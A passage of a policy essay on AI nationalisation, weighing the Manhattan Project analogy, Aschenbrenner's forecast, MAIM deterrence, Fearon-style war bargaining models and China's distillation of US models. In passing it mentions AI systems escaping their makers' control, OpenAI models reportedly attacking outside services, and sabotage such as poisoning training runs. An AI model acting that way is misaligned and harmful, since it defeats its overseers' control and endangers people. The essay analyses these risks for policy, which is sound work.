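- The commission also owned all the fissionable material in the country, whoever had produced it, and had to compensate the previous owners.
- Nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for making atomic weapons or their material.
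- All information about making weapons or bomb material was secret unless the commission released it. Passing it on with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty.
- The commission could not share information on industrial uses with any other country until Congress found that effective international safeguards existed. This shut out even Britain.

The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on international safeguards for atomic energy. In March 1946 a panel under two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, proposed an international authority that would own the world's dangerous atomic facilities, because it thought inspections alone would not be enough. Truman's negotiator, the financier Bernard Baruch, added penalties for violators that no member of the UN Security Council could veto, and he presented the plan on 14 June. Five days later the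 Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order, so that countries would ban the weapons before discussing how to enforce the ban. Neither government would take the first risky step, and according to the Energy Department's *Negotiating International Control*, neither showed the least inclination to change its position over the next six months. On 31 December ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council made the vote meaningless.

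A better plan would probably have failed as well. Stalin had ordered his own crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables showing that he approved a proposal for permanent inspection in November 1946, but only within the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up building a bomb.

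Bush and Conant told the government in September 1944 that the Western lead would last no more than three or four years, as Atomic Archive notes. The gap between the first American and Soviet tests was four years and six weeks. The CIA's estimate was less accurate. Five days before the Soviets tested their bomb on 29 August 1949, the agency repeated that they would most probably have one in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, found that analysts were still giving the 1953 date after the test, three days before Truman (1949) announced it on 23 September. Officials had overestimated Germany, which never came close to a bomb, and then underestimated the Soviet Union.

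Ten months after the discovery of fission, Roosevelt knew that an atomic bomb was conceivable, but his government had no convincing reason to think one was practical until July 1941. He and a very small group made the decisions. In a letter to Roosevelt, Bush (1942) lists the group's members as himself, Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and General George Marshall. They wanted to beat Germany. They used money, contracts, land seizures and secrecy, with legislation coming only after the war.

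Institutional control of the bomb became almost total within the United States but barely increased between countries. Technical control was hardly an issue, since a bomb does not act on its own. But a government could own every copy of an AI system that does act on its own and still fail to control it.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays about the coming decade in AI. One of them, *The Project*, predicts that the US government will end up running the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. The argument has four main premises:

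1. Superintelligence will decide who wins wars. A lead of a few months could be enough, and by the early 2030s the whole US arsenal will probably be obsolete.
2. The danger will become plain in time. After shocking advances in 2025 or 2026 and some frightening demonstrations, the mood in Washington will turn sombre in about 2026 or 2027.
3. Companies can't handle it. They can't protect their model weights from Chinese spies, their chief executives should not command such a weapon, and competition will stop them from slowing down when safety tests look ambiguous.
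4. Once officials see this, they will respond late and clumsily but with enormous force, as they did with the bomb and with Covid-19 in March 2020.

He predicted that a government project would be under way between late 2026 and 2028, with a trillion-dollar computing cluster and a few hundred researchers in a secure location. He thought this would not require literal nationalisation, because the labs might merge more or less voluntarily and work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. His main claim was that such a project would happen, whether or not it was a good idea. He was unsure whether the government would be competent, but he thought any alternative was worse.

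Trent Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the forecast relied on doubtful assumptions about how soon AGI would arrive. But Aschenbrenner's dates for AGI look much more plausible than they did in 2024, now that AI is doing week-long tasks and speeding up research at Anthropic.

The history only partly supports his second premise. He compares AI researchers to Szilard, whose warnings sounded fanciful until other physicists agreed with him. But agreement among physicists was not enough to start the project at full scale. The US government acted once it had a definite British plan and a cost estimate, and within months it was also at war. A general belief that superintelligence is near would not provide a plan, a cost estimate or a war.

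Aschenbrenner says that the need for security is almost enough on its own to justify a state project. The Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent for this argument because, despite its secrecy, it leaked to the Soviet Union. The government can still protect model weights better than a company can, and keeping out less capable spies has some value. But a state project that relied on a long lead over China would have to keep its secrets from its main rival, which the Manhattan Project failed to do.

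The step from the third premise to the fourth is the weakest. Even if companies need the state's help with security, safety and command, the state can provide that help without putting all the work into one project.

### How far the atomic analogy holds

Before 1942 there was no atomic industry. Companies built and ran the plants, but the government paid for everything and was the only customer. The Atomic Energy Act could abolish private ownership, and Congress could promise compensation cheaply, because so little was privately owned. AI, by contrast, comes from private companies with investors all over the world and more than a billion users. By 2024 the industry had attracted over a trillion dollars in private funding. A government that took over the labs would have to compensate their owners or fight them in court, and decide what to do about products that other businesses depend on.

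Peacetime precedents for a state takeover are hard to find. The closest American cases come from the First World War, when the Navy took over private radio stations and the government ran the railways and telephones, but all of them were returned by 1920. Secrecy would also be difficult. Many researchers at the labs are foreign citizens who could not easily get a security clearance, so classifying the work might destroy a lab instead of bringing it under control. Los Alamos also depended on foreigners, but they had few other places to go, whereas AI researchers today could take their knowledge to another country.

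The two projects also differ in their materials. Bomb makers needed uranium-235 or plutonium, which only huge plants could produce, so the state could control the weapon by owning the plants and the metal. But model weights are information, which a thief can copy in hours. The chips and data centres used to train and run the models are a better parallel. The pseudonymous writer jhallard argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that frontier labs increasingly resemble heavy industry, with land, gas turbines and large amounts of computing hardware. The US government has experience directing that sort of capital under the Defense Production Act, which it used to redirect medical supplies during Covid-19.

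The Manhattan Project is a better analogy for controlling the means of training new models than for controlling existing models. A government could decide who uses the largest data centres, but it could not recall what people have learned or downloaded.

A government takeover could also start for reasons unrelated to a leap in capability. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, on the blog Schneier on Security, proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially. The government could then buy them cheaply, and would be rescuing a weak industry rather than seizing a strong one.

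### Soft nationalisation

A rival forecast, also from 2024, is "soft" nationalisation, in which the government will take control gradually and will rarely need ownership. Its proponents argued that full nationalisation would provoke lawsuits, wipe out shareholder value and remove the competition that had put the United States ahead, while narrower measures could meet most of the same security goals. They listed thirteen groups of measures, each running from mild to severe. For example, oversight could range from reporting to permanent government inspectors inside a lab, control of staff from security clearances to conscription, and financial control from a minority stake to a full purchase.

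Three invented scenarios illustrate how the measures might combine. In the first, rival governments hire away top researchers in 2027, and the US government restricts researchers' travel and places liaison officers in the labs. In the second, China makes a breakthrough in autonomous drones in 2029, and the United States responds with clearances, permits for advanced chips and government seats on company boards. Only the third scenario, set in 2035, has the government buy a company outright, because the company's AI has made it easy to design biological weapons.

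One critic objected that contracts and inspections are ordinary regulation and that calling them nationalisation would confuse people. The proponents largely agreed. The term is also so loose that almost anything a government does to an AI company would count as evidence for the forecast, which makes the forecast hard to refute. To be useful, the term should apply only where the state can direct what a lab trains or releases. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in The Cairo Review, similarly warns that the word can obscure as much as it clarifies.

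### Why governments did not seem to mind

In 2021, governments were doing puzzlingly little about AGI. Several companies were openly trying to build it, and success might have let them hack weapons systems or dominate parts of the economy. Governments would have intervened if a company had announced a private nuclear arsenal, but they treated companies working on AGI like any other promising technology firm.

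People who discussed the puzzle at the time suggested that officials might think the companies were exaggerating, that governments might be incompetent, or that AI might spread too gradually to give any one company much power. Another suggestion was that officials put AGI in the same category as colonies on Mars, cheap fusion power and replacing national currencies with crypto. They had heard many such promises and ignored most of them without regret. This last explanation seems the most convincing, and it also fits Roosevelt's advisers in 1940, who heard from many inventors offering to win the war.

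If disbelief was the main reason, governments should have reacted as the models improved. They did, but forecasters misjudged the reaction in both directions. One wrote that, twenty years earlier, it would have seemed obvious that governments would be nationalising AI companies by the time a machine could pass almost any written exam. The same forecaster would also have expected a ban on research into dangerous viruses after Covid-19, and concluded that people intuitively underestimate how strongly governments stick to habit. Another replied that governments had reacted much more than expected to models of that ability. People tend to imagine governments either doing nothing or panicking, but most of what governments do lies somewhere in between.

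### The predictions in December 2026

| Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI agents widely automate software engineering by 2027 or 2028 (Aschenbrenner) | Largely true, and early |
| A frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems on its own (Aschenbrenner) | Partly true: OpenAI's models attacked outside services in July |
| Washington asks in about 2026 or 2027 whether it needs a Manhattan Project for AGI (Aschenbrenner) | True, and early |
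| The labs merge, their core researchers move to a secure site and Congress provides trillions, by 2028 at the latest (Aschenbrenner) | Not yet; the labs are still competitors |
| State control grows step by step, mostly without ownership (soft nationalisation) | Largely true |

In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for AI. By 2026, the fear of a government takeover had spread to the AI industry, as Wilkins reported in *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

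The government's actions in 2026 were closer to soft nationalisation. The White House began reviewing frontier models, and the Pentagon tried to dictate the terms on which Anthropic supplied its AI. That dispute is also evidence against Aschenbrenner's prediction of a fairly smooth partnership like the government's with Boeing. Defence contractors seldom refuse the government because it is their main customer, but Anthropic was less dependent on it and could refuse.

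His forecast still has up to two years to run, and the Manhattan Project also looked unlikely a few months before it started. But by his schedule the US government should now be close to deciding on a single project, and there is little sign that it is. The most likely reason is that officials have found they can get much of what they want from separate companies.

### Whether a state project would defeat its own aim

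A government takeover of AI development could be a mistake. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, warns in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* that "hasty securitised nationalisation" could entrench a concentration of power, though he mentions this only in passing, as one of several possible blunders. His main worry is the period between human-level AI and superintelligence, which he expects to last years. During that period, mass unemployment, frightened rival states and officials who don't understand the technology could make governments eager to act but likely to choose badly. Before then, he would prepare for job losses, widen access to AI and train officials, leaving detailed plans for superintelligence until later.

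The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is some evidence for his view. Truman wanted the May-Johnson bill passed quickly, but after ten months of argument Congress chose civilian control instead. There may not be time for such a long argument about AI, because the length of tasks it can do is now growing about sevenfold every ten months, which is a reason to have the argument early. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) makes a start by identifying four priorities and seven safety features for a project under direct US government control.

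Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman object to the race itself. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that a national race to superintelligence makes sense only on two assumptions. The winner must gain a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent, and states must be rational and aware of this. They accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would then be extremely dangerous, for three reasons:

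- **War.** Rivals would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it before it finished. The United States could avoid this only if they didn't understand the stakes, if it could hide the project, or if they expected to win. But if they didn't understand, there would be no race to win. Hiding so large a project is probably impossible, and a race that rivals expect to win is too close to leave time for safety.
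- **Loss of control.** An AI could gain such an advantage only by improving extremely fast, which leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling it. A system that could defeat any army would also be the worst one to lose control of.
- **Concentration of power.** The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies, and a coup would be much easier.

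Aschenbrenner argues for state control because he fears that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government. He trusts courts, Congress and generals who refuse illegal orders more than any company's board. But those checks work partly because a would-be dictator needs other people's cooperation, and AI could remove that need. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Neither state nor private ownership guarantees that an AI would do this.

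Advocates of racing can reply that the United States has no choice, because China will race anyway. They treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma instead, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. They illustrate this with invented payoffs of 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one side races, their table gives 2 to the side that holds back and 0 to the side that races. This contradicts their definition, so the calculation below swaps those two payoffs.

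Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is then worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better when

10*p* > 1 + *p*, or *p* > 1/9.

With these payoffs, holding back is worthwhile if there is at least about an 11% chance that the rival will too, so verification could be far from perfect. But the conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the threshold would rise to 50%, and above 10 the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma. If being the only one to hold back were worth −10 instead of 0, the threshold would be 58%. The second change is more troubling because the argument assumes that the other side would gain a decisive military advantage. A government that accepts this assumption could reasonably demand much better verification than the original payoffs would require.

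In a similar example from the paper, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider both outcomes equally disastrous, they will build it. They would prefer to hold back only if they could get the chance of China building it below 10%.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. The point about data centres still seems right, but the claim that the project would be easy to distinguish looks doubtful now that the most advanced research takes place inside companies that also sell AI to the public. An inspector who found a huge data centre would still have to establish what it was being used to train. Katzke and Futerman recognise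 that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with much less computing power.

The failure of the Baruch Plan is a further warning. Uranium plants were few and easy to recognise, and the Americans offered to put them under international ownership, but Stalin wanted his own bomb more than he wanted an agreement. AI, unlike the bomb, might escape its makers' control, and the prospect of a shared disaster could make restraint more attractive this time. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that, without a moratorium, a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

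Better security would not remove the danger of war. If China can steal the weights, an American project will speed up Chinese AI development, as the Manhattan Project sped up the Soviet bomb programme. Securing the weights would prevent this but give China a stronger reason to attack the data centres.

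## Would a rival state attack or bargain?

A rival that feared an American superintelligence project might try to sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose using that threat to keep the peace. They predict that no great power will stand by while another builds an AI that could dominate it, and that if every government expects its rivals to sabotage such a project, none will openly attempt one. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

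The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which a nuclear attack would bring a devastating reply. Under MAIM, however, a state attacks before its rival has the weapon. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A country could therefore practise MAIM without a force that survives a first strike, and its sabotage could deter even if nobody could prove who did it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM relies on both sides being ready to strike first, whereas peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain by doing so.

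MAIM is partly a prediction, since its proponents expect states to sabotage each other whatever anyone recommends. It is also a plan for making that sabotage less dangerous. Governments would say which activities alarm them, try mild sabotage before anything worse, build data centres far from cities, avoid hardening them too much, and work towards inspections. Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all of the research that produces the next generation of AI.

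The idea of attacking data centres predates MAIM. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2023 that countries agree to halt frontier AI and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the agreement. MAIM can begin without such an agreement.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps and estimates the probability of each. The first is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, there is a 60% chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%. These figures are personal judgments, and moving each by up to ten points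 could put the result anywhere from 15% to 39%.

### Seeing a bid for dominance and stopping it

A government can't deter a project that it doesn't know about. Satellites can find a data centre but can't show what is running inside it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress because better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, surprised senior US officials in January 2025 with R1, a model that cost much less to develop than its American competitors. An agency could also overestimate a rival's progress. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and conclude that China was close to superintelligence. Progress could come too fast for spies to report, or be spread over too many labs for them to follow. A country that catches a foreign spy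 inside a lab can't easily tell whether the spy was monitoring its progress or stealing its work.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes war more likely, but they argue this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also expect full automation of research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to react. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it could take only days or weeks.

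The evidence from 2026 mostly supports the critics on visibility. Even with inside access, METR could estimate Anthropic's acceleration only within a wide range. A foreign agency with a well-placed spy might have done as well, but one that relied on satellites and public benchmarks would have learned little. The evidence on timing is better for Hendrycks and Khoja, because the acceleration has so far been gradual enough for outsiders to study as it happened.

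Stopping a project looks easier than detecting it. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too big and hot to hide easily underground. Security at most labs is lax, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Mazarr replies that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. That is a strong objection to trying to destroy a whole industry, but a saboteur might only need to delay the leading lab. Delaney suggests that China could insert malicious code into an American training run, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the US military unable to trust its models.

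It is harder to say whether the threat would deter anyone. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, pointed out in March 2025 that a country that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged, so a country might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined country would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and that its refusal to negotiate would warn everyone else. This makes MAIM useful for delay, but that is a weaker claim than the original one, that no power would dare to try.

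### Escalation and red lines

Sabotage could lead to war, so the proposal depends on starting with mild actions. Delaney lists possible Chinese actions from least to most severe: cyberattacks, hiring criminals to cut cables or damage grid connections, assassinating researchers, firing missiles and using nuclear weapons. Each is much less likely than the one before. An early cyberattack would show Washington that China was serious and leave time to negotiate.

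The RAND critics expected something less orderly, a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side would watch the other with near paranoia and might attack on a misreading. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. This is fair as far as the prediction goes, but leaving data centres exposed is a choice that MAIM recommends, and it makes an attack easier. Mueller returns to the problem in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), observing that a country cannot both protect its AI as well as possible and reassure its rivals by keeping it vulnerable. American data centres also belong to private companies, which are very unlikely to agree to leave them vulnerable.

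A threat also has to be believable, and it helps if everyone knows what would trigger it. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, notes that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. AI development has no such line. The United States could add computing power and automation a little at a time, so that no single step seemed serious enough to risk a crisis over.

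Vague threats can still work, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. The comparison is imperfect because automation increases by degrees, without a clear event like a blackout. METR guesses that AI already accounts for most of the speed-up at Anthropic, yet there is no public sign that any government has threatened sabotage over it. If recursion is a red line, a lab could get very close to it before anyone objected.

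### Why states fight when both would lose

War destroys things that both sides want, so two rational states should usually prefer a deal. For example, if one has an 80% chance of winning, it could take roughly 80% of what they are disputing, and both would avoid the damage of a war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why such deals fail.

One obstacle to a bargain is private information. States know their own strength better than others do, and they have reasons to lie about it. In 1904 Japan had much better intelligence about Russia than Russia had about Japan. Japan's chief of staff put the chance of victory at about half if the attack began at once, while Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan could not correct them, because Russia would not have believed boasts, and explaining the war plan might have ruined it. A frontier lab has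 a similar problem, because evidence that would show a rival how strong its models are could also help the rival copy them.

Deals also fail when a state cannot commit to keeping them. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. If attacking first improves a country's chance of winning by more than the combined losses both sides would suffer in a war, no peaceful deal can hold. This is the danger in MAIM that most resembles the start of a nuclear war, since each government might attack because it expected the other to.

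A related problem leads to preventive action, meaning an attack or sabotage to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. A rising state would gladly promise to treat the other state well later, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it is stronger.

A simple model shows when this leads to war. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year, and a war would permanently settle who owns it. The declining state would win with probability *p* now and *p* − Δ from next year. It values a benefit next year at δ times the same benefit this year. War would reduce its payoff by *c* and its rival's by *k*.

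- If the declining state attacks now, it can expect *p*/(1 − δ) − *c*.
- If it waits, the most that its rival can give it this year is everything, which is worth 1.
- From next year the rival could get (1 − *p* + Δ)/(1 − δ) − *k* by fighting, so it will accept no less. This leaves the declining state at most (*p* − Δ)/(1 − δ) + *k*.

Attacking is therefore better than even the most generous peace when

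*p*/(1 − δ) − *c* > 1 + δ[(*p* − Δ)/(1 − δ) + *k*],

which simplifies to

δΔ/(1 − δ) > 1 − *p* + *c* + δ*k*.

The left side is what the declining state loses in later years as its power falls, and the right side is the most it can be offered in compensation. With *p* = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and both costs at 0.2, the left side is 9Δ and the right side is 0.88, so a fall of about 10 percentage points is enough to cause war. That assumes the declining state will get the whole benefit of avoiding a later war. If its rival gets the benefit instead, a fall of about 6 points is enough.

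The result depends heavily on how damaging the war would be. The table holds *p* and δ constant and measures the damage in years' worth of the disputed prize. In the last column, the leap is a gamble that either leaves the declining state as strong as before or reduces its chance of winning to zero.

| Cost of war to each side | Fall that makes peace fail | Equivalent chance of losing all power |
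|---|---|---|
| 0.2 years | 10 points | 20% |
| 1 year | 27 points | 53% |
| 2 years | 48 points | 96% |
| 3 years | No possible fall is enough | None |

A sudden leap is also more dangerous than slow growth that ends in the same place. A fall of 40 points spread evenly over ten years is only 4 points a year, and the rising state could in principle concede enough each year to keep the peace. If the same fall happened in a single year, it could not concede enough at the two lower costs in the table.

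### Nobody knows how far power would shift

Governments can estimate the current military balance by counting missiles, ships and soldiers, and they know that a nuclear war would be ruinous. They know far less about Δ, the amount of power a state would lose if its rival reached superintelligence first. Serious estimates of Δ range from almost none of the state's power to all of it.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, which applies Fearon's theory to AI, gives a more than 50% chance that a country which developed superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage. In the model, that is an expected fall of more than 25 points, which is enough for war if war would do little damage, but only about the threshold if the losses would equal a year of the prize. If China thought the United States had just a one-in-five chance of developing superintelligence alone, the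 expected fall would be only about 5 points and waiting would be better. A modest change in an intelligence estimate could therefore make attacking look better than waiting.

The United States can't reassure China by saying that its models are weaker than China fears, because it would say so whether or not it was true. Inspections could help, but *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* warns that they might backfire by showing a rival that it is further behind than it thought.

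Thirty years after his article on war, Fearon argued in Kreps and colleagues that Δ is probably small between nuclear powers. To escape nuclear deterrence, a country with superintelligence would have to destroy all of its enemy's weapons in one attack or build a nearly perfect defence. Either would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right without a realistic test. The other side could add decoys, choose its moves at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon concludes that fear of another country developing superintelligence first does not justify an intense arms race or a preventive attack.

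Fearon's argument is the best reason to doubt the premise behind MAIM. It challenges the model in two ways, because nuclear weapons make war extremely costly and also make changes in other kinds of power less important. But it applies mainly to conquest and coercion by states. Fearon says he has no considered view on whether AI systems could themselves become a threat, and a nuclear arsenal might be little use against an AI system that escaped its makers.

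Leaders also act on what they believe, as Mueller stresses in the same collection. If they believe a rival is about to neutralise their nuclear weapons, they may attack even if the rival could never do it. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military power of AI when its rival feels insecure. The US government would struggle to enforce this, because companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

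Under this model, sabotage appears to be a greater risk than open war. With the original figures, delaying a 10-point fall by one year is worth δΔ, or 0.09 of a year's prize. An operation with expected losses smaller than that, including those from retaliation, would be worthwhile even when a war would not. Kreps and colleagues include Mueller's partly reassuring point that attacks small enough to hide will usually do limited damage. Limited damage might still matter if a few months decided who led.

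### What the two sides could agree on

Verification was the weak point of the Baruch Plan, and it would be harder with AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about a country's other weapons. But the same AI model can plan deliveries or direct drones, and an inspector who examined it closely enough to tell how it was being used might also learn commercial and military secrets.

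They suggest that leading states and companies instead form a kind of cartel, with common standards that make military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Military systems might have to use different hardware, for example. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of large markets. This could make drones and other weapons easier to count. But it would do little about the danger that worries Hendrycks most, since a civilian lab could automate AI research without building a weapon.

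Delaney considers a more direct answer to the commitment problem. The United States could give its AI models a rule that they must refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a new model without the same rule. China would then have less to fear from American superintelligence. But China would have to be sure that the rule worked and that no secret model lacked it, and even developers can't yet be sure of that.

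Mazarr favours restraint and resilience over threats. Under his proposal, the United States and China would each promise not to attack the other's AI development, while keeping up in AI, improving their intelligence gathering and protecting data centres and essential services. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one side complete control. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience, and draws on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry.

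Resilience is probably the safer policy if Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual. It protects against terrorists, accidents and foreign states, and a government can start building it without anyone else's consent. If progress is sudden, though, well-protected data centres would leave a frightened rival with fewer mild ways to slow that progress, without reducing its reason to try.

### What China has done so far

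China might not want to stop American AI. Mueller suggests that it could let the Americans make the discoveries, then copy them and use them more effectively. Under that plan, sabotage would destroy what China hoped to copy. Mazarr wrote earlier in 2026 that most reports on official Chinese thinking described a gradual competition, in which wide use of AI mattered as much as having the best model.

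China's shortage of computing power gives it a reason to copy American models. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of the country's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia. The gap between models is much smaller. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public American ones. At the current doubling time, the length of tasks that AI can do grows by a factor of about 1.8 in three months. The true gap is larger, because American labs have stronger unreleased models.

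US officials attribute much of China's success to distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, September 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) quoted an unnamed US official who called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

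The dispute affects the risk of attack as well as trade. As long as China can learn from American models, its leaders can expect to stay close behind, so Δ stays small and waiting makes sense. The United States has good reasons to cut off access, including the fear that China could steal AI-assisted work on breaking encryption. But if distillation is the main thing keeping China close, stopping it would also remove one of China's best reasons to wait.

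Chinese officials have begun to speak more openly about losing control of AI. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, as the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026) reported. On 3 November the state planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering an AI system's whole life cycle, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (November 2026).

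These statements don't settle whether Beijing would bargain. A government that fears losing control has a reason to agree on limits, and the planned law would give Beijing more power over its own labs. But Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the same fear to make states willing to sabotage each other. An essay is also easy to publish, and Beijing might hope it would encourage the Americans to slow down while Chinese labs caught up. A law that delayed a Chinese model would be much better evidence of restraint.

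Talks have produced little so far. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement had no means of verification and did not limit AI development. When the two governments met in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters.

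China's behaviour therefore looks mainly like imitation, along with stricter rules at home and some tentative bargaining. There is no public evidence that it has sabotaged an American AI project, though a successful covert operation might leave none. China knew about the American lead early, and its government and companies chose to catch up, mainly through copying, domestic chips and freely available models. None of these methods gives either government more control over what the other builds. If automated research widened the American lead faster than China could copy, its leaders would have to choose again, perhaps within months and with poor information about how far behind they were.

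## Scenarios and tabletop exercises

No government has yet had to respond to an AI that can do all of its developers' research, so researchers use scenarios and tabletop exercises to study what officials might do. A scenario is a story, with dates, about how events might unfold. A tabletop exercise is a structured role-play in which people act as officials or executives and decide how to respond to an invented crisis.

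Scenarios and tabletop exercises are weaker evidence than the history of the bomb or of Covid-19, because their facts are invented. Writing a scenario shows whether a chain of plausible steps can reach an outcome without contradicting itself, but not how likely that outcome is. An exercise adds the decisions of people whom the designer doesn't control. It can also show that a player who wants to act has no legal or practical way to do so.

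A detailed scenario is almost certain to be wrong as a whole. If it has ten steps, and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. A vaguer scenario would be more likely to come true but harder to test. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who helped write the best-known AI scenario, discusses this trade-off in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). It therefore makes more sense to check a detailed scenario step by step than to ask whether all of it will come true.

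### What officials learn in *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with Lifland and three others. It follows a fictional American lab, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The team wrote the story one period at a time, discarded the first complete version and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo had written a shorter scenario in 2021, which correctly predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping export controls on AI chips.

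| Date in the story | What officials learn | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | OpenBrain shows them Agent-2, which is almost as good as the best human hackers and can run as thousands of copies | The President decides against nationalisation for now and adds security terms to a defence contract |
| Later that month | China has stolen Agent-2's weights | They put military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team and order cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little immediate damage |
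| May 2027 | An early version of Agent-3 suggests that AGI is imminent | They require security clearances for people working on the models |
| August 2027 | AI now does most of OpenBrain's research | They draw up plans to take computing power from trailing US companies, to bomb Chinese data centres and to deal with a rogue AI |
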